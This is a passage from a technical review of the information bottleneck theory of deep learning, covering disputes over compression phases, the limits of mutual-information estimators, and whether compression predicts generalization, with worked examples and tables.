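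To place a layer on the information plane, they divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and replaced each unit's activation with the number of its bin. A layer of three units thus maps each input to a triple of bin numbers. They ran all 4,096 patterns through the network and counted how often each triple occurred. Because the network adds no noise, the input determines the triple, and the estimate of I(X;U) is the entropy of the triples. This estimate ranges from zero, when all patterns share one triple, to 12 bits, when each pattern has its own.

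Repeating these estimates throughout training gave each layer a path with two phases. In the short fitting phase, the estimated I(U;Y) rose quickly as the network learned the labels. In the much longer compression phase, the estimated I(X;U) slowly fell. With little training data, the estimated I(U;Y) also fell late in training, which the researchers interpreted as overfitting.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the two phases to stochastic gradient descent, which calculates each change to the weights from a random batch of examples. Early in training, most batches give changes in similar directions, and the weights move towards a lower loss. Once the training error is small, the average change is smaller than the random differences between batches, and the weights move mostly at random. They argued that this diffusion adds randomness wherever it does not raise the training error, and so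 removes details of the input that are not needed to predict the label. They also believed that the compression phase was why deep networks generalize well.

### Changing the activation function

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the result with the original code. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU's output has no upper limit, so they found the largest activation over the whole training run and placed 100 equal bins between the smallest and largest values. The estimated I(X;U) rose throughout training in every ReLU layer.

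The same contrast appeared in larger networks trained on MNIST, using an estimator that adds Gaussian noise to each activation instead of binning it. The tanh network compressed, while the ReLU network did so only in its final classification layer, whose units, like tanh units, level off for large positive and negative inputs. A third estimator, based on distances between nearest neighbors, gave similar results.

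A model with one hidden unit shows how the activation function can produce this difference. The input X is drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, and the unit computes tanh(wX) or ReLU(wX) for a weight w. Saxe and colleagues calculated the exact binned information as w grows. The table gives values for 30 bins between −1 and 1 for tanh, and for bins of the same width without an upper limit for ReLU.

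| Weight w | tanh (bits) | ReLU (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 6.8 |

At w = 0.1, the tanh activations occupy only a few bins around zero. At w = 1, they spread almost evenly over all 30 bins. At larger weights, most activations are close to −1 or 1 and fall into the two outermost bins, so the binned information approaches one bit. Training usually starts with small weights and increases them, which moves a tanh unit down this column, so its binned information rises and then falls. For ReLU, half of the inputs always give an output of zero, and the outputs for the other half spread over more and more bins, so each tenfold increase in w eventually adds about 1.7 bits.

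The binned figures can contradict what the activation functions do to the input. A tanh unit's binned information falls, even though tanh never gives two different inputs the same output and so loses nothing, however large the unit's weight. ReLU discards half of its inputs by sending every negative one to zero, yet its binned information rises.

### Linear networks and full batches

Saxe and colleagues also tested the proposed cause by training networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example for each update and so removes the differences between batches. The tanh networks compressed about as much as before, so compression does not require random batches. The change from drift to diffusion also occurred in networks that did not compress, which shows that diffusion is not sufficient for compression. Random batches and diffusion may still affect how much networks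 compress, since a later study by Cheng and colleagues found stronger compression in the output layer with stochastic gradient descent than with Adam, another common training method.

In deep linear networks, which have no activation function, the information that a layer keeps about the input can be calculated exactly. In one experiment, a linear "teacher" network generated noisy targets from Gaussian inputs, and deep linear "student" networks learned to predict them. This information never fell during training, although some of the students generalized well.

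One unit is enough to show why. If U = wX plus noise of variance σ², and X is a standard Gaussian, then

I(X;U) = ½ log₂(1 + w²/σ²).

With σ = 0.1, the information is 0.5 bits at w = 0.1 and 3.3 bits at w = 1. A linear unit never saturates, so its information rises as long as training increases the weight.

The formula can also give different information values for networks that make the same predictions. If the weight into the hidden unit is multiplied by 10 and the weight out of it is divided by 10, the network without noise makes exactly the same predictions. But at w = 1, its calculated information rises from 3.3 to 6.6 bits, because the noise exists only in the calculation. Saxe and colleagues describe a family of linear networks that make identical predictions but differ in information. The same rescaling works for ReLU networks, so a fixed bin width has no natural meaning for them.

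Their last experiment supports part of the original idea. Only some of the inputs were relevant to the task. Information about the irrelevant inputs fell during training, even when information about the whole input kept rising. But this drop occurred while the network was learning the labels, not in a later phase. A network can therefore suppress irrelevant details without a compression phase, and a plot of the total I(X;U) may not reveal this suppression.

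### How the two sides responded

Neither side abandoned its main claim. In a revised abstract, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2018) still described "fast empirical error minimization followed by slow representation compression for each layer." They also claimed that the layers end up very close to the best trade-off the bottleneck allows, and gave a new argument for the computational benefit of hidden layers.

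The 2019 version of *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* emphasized measurement more than the 2018 version did. The 2018 abstract attributed the path on the information plane mainly to the activation function. The 2019 abstract attributed the contested findings to the assumptions needed to obtain a finite value of I(X;U), and described the activation function's role as a result for simple binning. Saxe and colleagues also limited their claim about ReLU to "standard training procedures" and added that a more accurate estimator would not remove the problem.

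Other researchers suspected that measuring with fixed bins had masked compression in ReLU networks. Chelombiev and colleagues used adaptive bins, resetting the boundaries for every layer and every pass through the data so that each bin held an equal share of the current activations. Measured this way, some ReLU networks showed compression, depending on their random initial weights, but on average they did not. Information could fall and then rise, rise and then fall, only rise, or stay the same. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made ReLU networks compress.

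Adaptive bins solve the problem of scale, because multiplying all of a layer's activations by 10 also multiplies the bin boundaries by 10. The estimate can then fall only if the arrangement of the activations changes. But the bins are still not part of the network, and narrow bins in crowded regions make the result hard to interpret.

Noshad and colleagues used another estimator, which combines binning with random hashing, and found compression in both tanh and ReLU networks. By 2023, Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun described the evidence on compression as inconsistent, a concession from Shwartz-Ziv, who had led the 2017 study.

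### Why the exact information stays the same

*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) reviews these studies and explains why their results were hard to reconcile. The exact I(X;U) of an ordinary network almost never changes during training, so a curve that rises and falls must show something other than the exact I(X;U).

When the inputs are continuous, the exact I(X;U) is infinite before, during and after training. A real number has infinitely many digits, and a tanh unit preserves all the information in them. Each additional binary digit of the activation therefore adds roughly one bit of information about the input, without limit. Geiger cites a theorem that covers tanh, sigmoid and leaky ReLU, which lets negative inputs through at a reduced slope. Tishby and Zaslavsky had already noted the problem in 2015.

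If the only possible inputs are the n examples in a dataset, the information is finite, but almost every choice of weights gives different inputs different representations. I(X;U) is therefore log n throughout training, and I(U;Y) equals I(X;Y) in every layer, even before training. The 2017 network is an example. Its exact I(X;U) was 12 bits as long as no two of the 4,096 patterns had exactly the same activations, as one would expect in a tanh network with typical weights.

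Computers store activations with limited precision, so when weights are very large, two different tanh outputs can round to the same number. This is real compression, but it requires much larger weights than it takes for two activations to fall into the same one of 30 bins.

### Three points and two bin widths

A binned estimate depends on distances between representations. Suppose there are three equally likely inputs, and a hidden unit places each at a point between 0 and 1. Inputs a and b have one label, and input c has the other. Early in training the points are evenly spaced, and later a and b lie close together and far from c:

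| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Late | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

All three points are distinct at both times, so the exact I(X;U) is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and the exact I(U;Y) is 0.92 bits. The binned values, with bins that start at 0, are:

| | Early I(X;U) | Late I(X;U) | Early I(U;Y) | Late I(U;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Bins of width 0.2 | 1.58 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
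| Bins of width 0.5 | 0 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |

The network appears to compress its input without any fitting when the bins are narrow, but to learn about both the input and the label without compressing when the bins are wide. Bins of width 0.01 would show no change.

Narrow and wide bins give the same result for the final arrangement, in which a and b have moved close together and c has moved away. This clustering is geometric compression, and a lossy description of the representations can exploit it. The change in the network is real and probably interesting, but a later layer could still distinguish a from b.

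Halving every activation has the same effect on a binned estimate of mutual information as doubling the bin width, so weight decay can produce apparent compression just by shrinking the activations. Estimators that add Gaussian noise behave similarly, with noise width in place of bin width.

The number of units in a layer also limits the estimate. Two units with 30 bins each have 900 possible combinations, so the estimate for a two-unit layer cannot exceed 9.8 bits. Three units have 27,000 combinations, more than enough for 4,096 patterns. This limit may explain part of the apparent loss of information in networks that narrow from layer to layer. Geiger describes a network by Schiemer and Ye in which a layer of 2 units preceded one of 12. The estimated I(X;U) was higher in the later layer throughout training, which would violate the data processing inequality if the estimates were exact.

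Wide layers have the opposite problem, because they have so many possible combinations of bins that nearly every input gets its own. Goldfeld and colleagues found that the estimate for a convolutional network stayed near log n in every layer, even with only two bins per unit.

Estimates of I(U;Y) can also have large errors. In one study that Geiger reviewed, the estimate for the last layer of an MNIST network was about 1 bit, although the network reached 96.93% accuracy. Fano's inequality limits how accurate a prediction can be for a given amount of information. If the ten digits are equally common, that accuracy requires at least 3.0 bits. The estimator's blur was probably too wide.

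### Networks with noise of their own

The problem of infinite information disappears if the network is noisy. Goldfeld and colleagues (2019) added independent Gaussian noise to the output of every unit, in training and in use. The noise limits what later layers can distinguish, so I(X;U) is finite and is a property of the network rather than of the estimator.

With two equally likely inputs and noise of standard deviation σ, I(X;U) depends on how far apart their representations are. At a distance of 6σ, the noisy output almost always identifies the input, and I(X;U) is 0.99 bits. It falls to 0.49 bits at 2σ and about 0.04 bits at 0.5σ. Moving representations closer together therefore destroys information, because the noise makes them harder to tell apart before they reach the next layer.

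Goldfeld and colleagues estimated I(X;U) by running inputs through the noisy layers and using the known distribution of the noise. In a network with the same layer sizes as the 2017 network, I(X;U) could fall, rise and fall again several times, so there was no single compression phase. When it was low, the representations formed tight clusters. Over training, the representations of inputs from the same class moved much closer together than those of inputs from different classes. The tanh networks did not compress when trained with a penalty that keeps the weight matrices close to orthonormal, which limits how much a layer can stretch or squeeze its input.

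They then compared these results with a simple binned entropy and found a similar pattern. The older plots therefore have some value, because a binned curve can track clustering even though it does not measure the mutual information of a noiseless network. On this reading, the 2017 study found a real change in how the representations were arranged but mislabeled it as a change in mutual information.

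Adding noise to a network does not guarantee that it will compress its inputs. Kirsch and colleagues trained a noisy 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. With mild penalties that encouraged small or clustered representations, I(X;U) fell in a separate phase of training. Without the penalties, the network did not seem to compress its inputs.

Gabrié and colleagues instead used methods from statistical physics. Their formulas give the entropy of very wide layers if the weight matrices satisfy certain symmetry conditions, so they designed networks that kept satisfying those conditions during training. They assumed noise with variance 0.00001 only to make the information finite. In networks that mixed linear and ReLU layers, I(X;U) fell for most of training, sometimes after a short rise. Replacing ReLU with a clipped linear function, which is flat at both ends, gave similar results. When every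 layer used the clipped function, the outcome depended on the size of the initial weights.

This result contradicts the simple rule that tanh-like units compress and ReLU units do not. It is weaker evidence about ordinary networks, because the weights had to satisfy unusual conditions and the noise was again present only in the analysis.

### Exact measurement in discrete networks

If a network's activations take only a few values, information is finite and can be measured without arbitrary bins. Nguyen and Choi trained such a network on the 2017 task. Each unit output 0 or 1 at random, with probabilities set by the previous layer, so they could calculate both kinds of information exactly. Both rose throughout training, more slowly in deeper layers. No compression phase appeared, even when they added a version of the bottleneck objective to the loss.

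Raj and colleagues studied deterministic networks whose weights and activations were restricted to −1 and 1. On MNIST and the 2017 task, I(X;U) fell while I(U;Y) rose, so fitting and compression happened together. Because the hidden activations were discrete, the drop in I(X;U) was a real loss of information. Balda and colleagues measured only the information that a network's predicted label, which is also discrete, carries about the input. This information rose during training, and they proved a lower bound on it that increases with training time.

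Units that output only two values are far from ordinary practice. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen came closer in *Information Bottleneck: Exact Analysis of (Quantized) Neural Networks* (2022). They quantized whole networks, which limited activations to a finite set of values and let them compute the mutual information exactly. In all their experiments, they observed a fitting phase in every layer and a compression phase in the output layer. In the hidden layers, compression depended on the activation function.

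Both sides can claim support from this study. It shows that the 2017 pattern can occur without measurement error, and that some networks lack it in their hidden layers, as Saxe and colleagues had found. A quantized network itself rounds its activations, so when a tanh unit saturates, different inputs produce the same value. At standard precision, most of those inputs would still produce different values.

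### Twenty studies compared

Geiger's 2020 review covers 20 studies that tracked I(X;U) and I(U;Y) during training. Six reported compression, five reported none, and nine had mixed results. The studies estimated these quantities with binning, Gaussian blurring, nearest neighbors, neural estimators and several other methods. Their results cannot be compared directly because each method responds to distance differently, so two studies that seem to disagree may both be right about what they measured.

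The count therefore does not show how common compression is, but some patterns appear across methods. Most studies observed a fitting phase. Several found compression in the final softmax layer, which turns a network's scores into class probabilities. Geiger's explanation is that as a classifier becomes more confident, its output for each image approaches 1 for one class and 0 for the rest, so fewer distinct outputs remain. Convolutional layers usually kept I(X;U) near log n, as an invertible function would.

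Geiger concludes that compression on the information plane is usually compatible with geometric compression, in which the activations either cluster or shrink overall. Geiger is sceptical that this compression helps on new data, but defends the information plane as a tool because it summarizes the geometry of a whole layer in two numbers. Using it this way is reasonable as long as a study reports the bin width or noise level and shows how the curves change with it.

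### Language model pretraining as lossy compression

All of these networks are tiny by current standards. In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) looked for the two phases in large language models. They mainly used OLMo2, a family of open models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters whose developers released versions saved during pretraining. The inputs were 10,000 samples of web text, each up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words) long.

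Ordinary binning would need far too much memory, so they used a "soft" version:

1. Rescale every representation to length 1, which leaves only its direction.
2. Pick 100 reference directions at random and calculate the cosine of the angle between the representation and each one.
3. Divide the cosines by a small temperature, exponentiate them and normalize, to obtain 100 weights that add up to 1.
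4. Average the weights over all representations in a layer and calculate the entropy of the result.
5. Repeat the last step for the representations that share a label, such as the same current token, and average these entropies over labels.

The mutual information is the entropy from step 4 minus the average from step 5. They divided it by its largest possible value, log 100, and averaged it over all layers. The temperature depends on the number of coordinates in the representation. For the largest model, with 5,120 coordinates, it is about 0.005, so a reference direction whose cosine is one standard deviation above the average gets about 20 times the typical weight.

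X was the current token, or the last two, three or four tokens, and Y was the same number of tokens that follow. In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about Y first increased, and then information about X fell as the prediction loss began to level off. The 32-billion-parameter model behaved similarly. The smallest model completed the first phase but then oscillated and did not compress much. The pattern for the 7-billion-parameter model also appeared with 50 reference directions and with two other collections of text.

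Results for other model families were less regular. The 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 resembled the smallest OLMo2 model. Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters showed both phases, but the 6.9-billion-parameter version was still expanding its representations late in training. Conklin and colleagues suggest that this larger model had not trained long enough, since it was trained on only about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo2 model. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the prediction of two phases harder to refute.

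They compare their findings directly with the 2017 experiment, which they mistakenly describe as a study of MNIST, but the quantities differ. Rescaling removes the effect of size, so growing weights alone can't produce the result. More importantly, X was the entire input in 2017 but is only the last few tokens here. A language model's representation depends on all the preceding tokens, up to 511 in these samples.

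This makes a fall in I(X;U) ambiguous. For example, early in training, representations of the token "bank" may all point in much the same direction, so the token and the direction are closely linked. If the model later learns to separate river banks from savings banks, those representations spread out, and the information that the direction carries about the token can fall even though the model has only added information about context. Conklin and colleagues find that information about the last three or four tokens falls as well, which makes this explanation less likely for short contexts. It could still apply to longer contexts, which they could not measure because long sequences of tokens rarely repeat.

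Their claim that models approach "optimal compression" has a related weakness. They measure optimality by the ratio I(U;Y)/I(X;U), with 1 as the upper limit. The data processing inequality guarantees this limit only if X includes everything the representation depends on. If X is short, the representation may contain useful information from earlier tokens that X leaves out. Suppose a representation stores only the previous token, which fully determines the next one, and the current token is independent of both. If X is the current token and Y is the next, I(X;U) is zero but I(U;Y) is not, so the ratio has no upper limit. Some of their four-token estimates exceeded 1, which they attribute to sparse data.

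Even with a complete X, the ratio cannot always reach 1. In the four-value example with noisy labels, it never exceeds 0.64. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that the true limit may be lower than the one they use, but they could not calculate it for a full vocabulary.

Across 47 finished models, the study's ratio correlated at 0.52 with the average score on six benchmarks, so it reflects something relevant to performance. It is best understood as a measure of how closely the directions of representations follow nearby tokens, and it does not show that the model has lost information about its whole input.

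### How much of its input each layer preserves

In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how accurately a decoder can reconstruct a layer's own input from its output, rather than measuring mutual information. They tested nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, including AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B0.

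A convolutional layer applies the same filters to many small patches of its input. They therefore took one patch from each of 40,000 images, recorded the layer's output for it, and fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct the patch. They tested the decoder on patches from another 8,000 images. Recoverability is the share of variance that the reconstruction explains:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of the patches).

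To isolate the effect of training, they repeated the procedure with random weights in the layer under study. The earlier layers kept their trained weights, and the patches stayed the same. The difference in R² between the trained and random layers shows whether training made the layer preserve more or less of its input.

In seven of the nine networks, recoverability in the layers with filters larger than one pixel fell from about 1.0 at the start to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the end. Most of this decline came from the shape of the layers and the variety of their inputs. Four layers of ResNet50 have the same shape, with 1,152 input values per patch and 128 outputs, yet their recoverability was 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. The layer at 0.85 had the least varied patches, as measured by the number of directions needed to explain 98% of their variance.

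The effect of training was small and inconsistent:

| Network and dataset | Average change in R² due to training |
|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | −0.103 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | −0.043 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | −0.029 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | −0.003 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | +0.006 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | +0.035 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | +0.039 |

When four CIFAR versions are included, training lowered recoverability in 10 of 13 models. Four of those changes were no larger than about 0.01, which Spiridonov and colleagues regard as within the uncertainty from the choice of decoder. Different properties of the trained weights had opposite effects. Giving random layers the trained weights' singular vectors, which determine the directions a layer responds to, raised recoverability in 11 of 13 models. Copying the singular values, which determine how strongly the layer responds to each direction,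 lowered recoverability in all 13, as did matching how often the units are active.

Recoverability also differs from the 2017 quantity. It concerns a layer's immediate input, not the image that entered the network, and the study compares trained weights with random ones instead of following a layer through training. Recoverability also depends on the decoder, like the predictor-relative information of Xu and colleagues, as Spiridonov and colleagues point out. Larger decoders recovered more from layers that had a real bottleneck.

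A layer can have a high R² even if the network as a whole compresses its inputs. In the last convolutional layer of VGG16, R² was 0.98 after training on CIFAR-10 and 0.75 after training on CIFAR-100. Averaged over the layers, the gap between the two datasets was almost the same with random weights, so it came from the layers' inputs rather than their trained weights. With only ten classes to separate, earlier layers had probably already reduced the images to fewer directions, so the last layer could preserve nearly everything it received.

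### Remaining disagreements and a decisive test

Researchers now broadly agree that the exact I(X;U) of an ordinary, noiseless network is infinite or nearly constant, and that most compression curves reflect the geometry of the representations. Activations in tanh networks often cluster or saturate during training, and output layers usually become less varied as predictions become more confident. Few researchers would still argue that hidden layers always go through two phases, fitting and then compression, or that random batches are necessary to produce this pattern.

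It remains unclear how often hidden layers in large modern networks cluster inputs of the same class, and whether they do so mainly after the training loss has levelled off. Researchers could test this in noiseless networks without estimating mutual information. They could save the network at regular intervals and measure the ratio of distances within classes to distances between classes, on both training and new images. Doubling all of a layer's activations would not change this ratio, and computing it would not require choosing a bin width.

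Testing the information claim itself requires networks that include noise or rounding in their computation, both in training and in use. The scale of the activations then matters, because doubling a layer's outputs reduces the effect of its noise. The experiment should measure I(X;U|Y) separately from I(U;Y) at each checkpoint, since the original theory predicts a late fall only in information that the label does not explain. It should cover tanh and ReLU networks, with and without weight decay, at several noise levels. The two-phase account would be largely right if I(X;U|Y) fell late in training in nearly all of these networks, while Saxe and colleagues would be largely right if it fell only in those with saturating units or weight decay.

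Scale is the main obstacle. In a layer with thousands of units, moderate noise may leave all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 distinguishable, and the estimate would then stay at log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, whatever the network learned. The noise has to be strong enough to make some images indistinguishable but weak enough for the network to still classify images well, and for very wide layers no noise level may do both.

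## Whether compression predicts generalization

Even if a network compresses its inputs, it may do no better on new data. Researchers have tested three claims about the connection:

- Among trained networks, those that compress more have a smaller generalization error.
- Making a network compress more reduces its generalization error.
- No network generalizes well without compressing.

Evidence for one claim does not establish the others. For instance, weight decay might cause both compression and good generalization, in which case the two would be correlated even if compression had no effect on generalization. A penalty might also help one network without being necessary for others.

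The answer also depends on whether a study predicts generalization error (the gap between training and test performance) or accuracy. A network that gives every input the same answer compresses completely and has no expected generalization error, but it is useless. Compression can therefore accompany low accuracy even when the generalization error is small.

### Information in the representation and in the encoder

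The bound of Kawaguchi and colleagues contains both I(X;U|Y) and I(W_e;S), and they tested whether the two together predict the generalization gap better than either does alone. They trained 540 residual networks on CIFAR-10, each on 15,000 images. The networks covered every combination of three depths, three weight decays and three batch sizes, with four random seeds and five training sets for each combination. Yang and colleagues later reused this design.

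These networks are deterministic, so the researchers made I(X;U|Y) finite by adding Gaussian noise to the representations, for the analysis only. To estimate I(W_e;S), they approximated the distribution of trained weights with Gaussians and compared it across training samples. The table shows how well several measures predicted the gap. Spearman's rank correlation depends only on the order of the networks, while Pearson's linear correlation is high only if the points lie near a straight line.

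| Measure | Rank correlation, gap in loss | Linear correlation, gap in loss | Rank correlation, gap in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I(X;U\|Y), average over layers | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| I(X;U\|Y), lowest layer | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Information between whole network and training set | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Sum of both terms, lowest layer | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Sum of both terms, average over layers | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

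The sum's lowest value over the layers did best in every column, and it is also the choice the theorem supports. But its rank correlation was barely higher than that of the average of I(X;U|Y) alone, and averaging the sum over layers roughly halved its correlation. The 540 networks also cover only 27 combinations of depth, weight decay and batch size, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

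A smaller experiment tried to hold I(X;U) constant while training 216 networks with noisy representations to sort points in a plane into five classes. A constraint kept one estimate of I(X;U) at 1.5, about half its usual value. If I(X;U) were constant, it could not predict the gap, but a second estimate of it still had a linear correlation of 0.37 with the gap.

The second estimate, the average relative entropy between the representation distributions of two inputs, is an upper bound on I(X;U). It keeps growing as clusters move apart, even after I(X;U) has stopped growing. For two equally common clusters, increasing the separation from 6 to 12 noise widths leaves I(X;U) at about 0.69 nats but raises the bound from 9 to 36 nats. The correlation of 0.37 may therefore reflect the distances between representations more than the information they carry. Conditioning on the label and adding the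 encoder's information raised the correlation only to 0.41.

### When information and clustering disagree

Measuring a representation's compression by distances and by information can lead to opposite conclusions. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, compared the two kinds of compression in about 500 networks. They measured geometric compression as the variance within each class divided by the squared distance between class centers, so a low ratio means tight, well-separated clusters.

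A simple case shows why the measures can disagree. Suppose the representation has one coordinate, the centers of two classes are 4 apart, and the encoder's means for each class follow a Gaussian with standard deviation s. If the encoder adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, then I(X;U|Y) = ½ log₂(1 + s²/σ²), and the variance within a class is s² + σ².

| s | σ | I(X;U\|Y) in bits | Variance ÷ squared distance |
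|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 6.6 | 0.001 |

The two encoders with 0.5 bits have very different clusters. The encoder in the last row has clusters as tight as those in the first row but keeps 13 times as much information, because its noise is so small. If σ stays fixed, tighter clusters mean less information, as Goldfeld and colleagues found in networks with constant noise.

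Adilova and colleagues therefore chose networks whose noise can vary. They trained one group with Fischer's conditional entropy bottleneck, where the encoder learns how much noise to add to each input. This group included a fully connected network, LeNet5, a wide residual network and DenseNet121, trained on FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They varied the weight on the prediction loss and estimated I(X;U|Y) from the penalty, which is an upper bound on it.

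The other group consisted of ResNet-18, VGG11, DenseNet121 and a small language model that classified news articles. These networks used Gaussian dropout, which multiplies each activation by random noise with mean 1, so larger activations get more noise. Adilova and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, I(X;U) is finite in such networks if their activation functions are smooth, like tanh. For this group, the researchers kept the noise level fixed and added a term to the loss that either rewarded or penalized tight clusters. They estimated I(X;U) as the difference between two entropies, each estimated by a neural network trained to model the representations. Both entropy estimates tend to be too high, and the errors only partly cancel, so the result is not guaranteed to be an upper or lower bound.

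In both groups, networks with tighter clusters tended to hold more information about the input. The rank correlation between information and the clustering ratio on the training data was about −0.75 in the bottleneck networks and about −0.5 in the dropout networks. A larger weight on the prediction loss probably explains the first correlation, since it pushes the encoder both to separate the classes and to reduce its noise.

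Neither information nor clustering predicted the generalization gap well. In the bottleneck networks, the rank correlation between information and the gap was roughly 0.3, so more compressed networks tended to have a slightly smaller gap. But information also correlated with training accuracy (0.59), because the most compressed networks underfitted. In the dropout networks, the correlation with the gap was about 0.1 for information and almost zero for clustering.

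The correlation between information and clustering was negative in a set of underfitting networks (−0.54) but positive in a well-fitted set (0.27) and an overfitting set (0.37). Adilova and colleagues suspect that generalization influences both measures, which would make it a confounder rather than a consequence of compression. This is possible, but the sets also differ in dataset, architecture or training settings, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of generalization.

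### Binary networks

Errors in estimating information could hide a real link between compression and generalization. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, largely avoided this problem by training 375 networks whose fully connected hidden units output only 0 or 1. For such a layer, I(X;U) equals the entropy of its output patterns.

Wide layers are still a problem, as they are for binned estimates. Ten binary units have 1,024 possible patterns, which 10,000 test images can cover adequately, but twenty units have about a million, far more than those images can cover. Nothnagel and Geiger therefore concentrated on layers of about ten units or fewer, and they consider several earlier measurements on quantized networks unreliable for this reason.

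In a large majority of cases, their networks compressed, with I(X;U) ending at least 25% below its peak. But more compressed networks were not consistently more accurate. Across 19 combinations of dataset, architecture and layer, the rank correlation between I(X;U) and test accuracy ranged from −0.76 to 0.86. It was positive in 12 combinations, meaning that more compression went with lower accuracy, and negative in the other 7.

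The architectures explain part of this spread. In some groups, the networks differed in the width of one layer, which had between two and ten units. Two binary units can produce only four patterns, too few to separate ten classes, so the narrowest networks lost both information and accuracy. For LeNet5, whose convolutional layers were not binary, the correlation was negative on all three image datasets, though not significantly on FashionMNIST. Compression may therefore improve accuracy when a network holds more information than it needs to separate the classes, and reduce accuracy otherwise. The study reports only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether compression reduced the generalization error.

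### Prequential regret

Yang and colleagues instead measure how much a network had to learn from its training labels. They use prequential regret, the extra code length needed to encode the labels while the network is still learning. Early labels need long codes because the network predicts them poorly, and the codes get shorter as it learns.

Yang and colleagues compute the regret as follows:

1. Divide the training set into about 40 blocks, each larger than the one before.
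2. Encode the first block with equal probability for every class.
3. Train the network on all the blocks sent so far, starting from its previous weights. Use it to encode the next block, where each label costs −log₂ of the probability that the network gives it. Add the cost to the total, and repeat until no blocks remain.
4. Train on the whole set, calculate the final network's cost for all the training labels, and subtract it from the total.

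If 1,000 images in ten classes are split into blocks of 100, 300 and 600, encoding the first block's labels takes 3.32 bits each, or 332 bits in all. If the next two blocks take 2 bits and 1 bit per label, each adds 600 bits, for a total of 1,532. If the final network can encode all 1,000 labels at 0.05 bits each, or 50 bits, the regret is the difference of 1,482 bits, about 1.5 bits per image. The regret is lower for a network that finds the pattern after few examples than for one that must memorize each label.

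On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues repeated the 540-network design of Kawaguchi and colleagues. The linear correlation between regret per image and the generalization gap was 0.92 for both loss and error rate, and the rank correlation was 0.88 for both. The best measure from the earlier study had linear correlations of 0.85 for loss and 0.76 for error rate. As in the earlier study, these figures exclude networks with a training accuracy of 85% or less.

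On CIFAR-100 they trained 99 residual networks, each on all 50,000 training images, and again reported linear correlations above 0.9. Depth ranged from 18 to 152 layers, but most of the networks had 34 layers and differed only in dropout or weight decay. Three networks had negative regret, which cannot be a description length. All three had training accuracy below 25%, so they fall outside the theory, which assumes a network that nearly fits its training data.

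The correlations are impressive, but they have a simple explanation. Each block is new to the network that encodes it, so its code length is a test loss. On CIFAR-10, the last block contains about 1,800 images, encoded by a network that has trained on the other 13,200. Regret per image is therefore the test loss averaged over the course of learning, minus the final training loss. The generalization gap is the final test loss minus the same training loss. We should expect the two to be highly correlated whether or not compression causes generalization.

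Yang and colleagues emphasize that regret needs no data beyond the training set, but the same is true of cross-validation, which holds out part of the training set for testing. Their comparison omits the obvious baseline, the loss on the last block alone. Their training schedule for computing regret also processes about six times as many images as a single ordinary run.

The paper also derives a bound on the test error from the regret, using Blum and Langford's game of sending labels, but the bound is never informative. Alice's code for the network depends on which inputs are in the training set, so her message must also identify that set. With 10,000 training and 10,000 test examples, this takes about 20,000 bits, and dividing the message length by n gives a bound of at least 200%. The theorem's more exact formula doesn't help, because it always allows an error on every test example. Once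 a message has identified the training set, describing a rule that is right on that set and wrong everywhere else takes very few extra bits. The case for regret therefore rests on the experiments.

### Counting the directions that matter

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, measure compression by counting the directions in which a layer's representations vary. They scale the variation in each direction by how strongly later layers could amplify it, and ignore directions whose effect would be negligible. Their "Riemannian Dimension" combines these counts with the layers' sizes. It can be small for a network with many parameters if the representations vary in few directions.

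They calculated the dimension for six residual networks on CIFAR-10 and seven fully connected networks on MNIST. In both groups, the network with the most parameters had the lowest dimension. Their published figures imply that dimension and generalization gap have a rank correlation of 0.89 on CIFAR-10 but −0.07 on MNIST, where the gaps were all between 1.6 and 2.2 percentage points.

Six networks are too few to show much, and on CIFAR-10 the number of parameters predicts the gap even better, with a rank correlation of −0.94. The study would need networks of equal size and different gaps to show that the dimension adds anything. The bound is also not informative yet. It grows with the square root of the dimension divided by n, which is about 7 for the best CIFAR-10 network, ignoring constants. The calculation also replaces a sensitivity term with a product of weight norms that is not guaranteed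 to be large enough.

### Changing compression on purpose

Penalty experiments come closer to testing cause and effect because the researcher chooses how strongly to compress. If networks are trained alike except for the penalty, a difference in test performance can be attributed to the penalty, but not necessarily to compression, because the penalty changes other things too.

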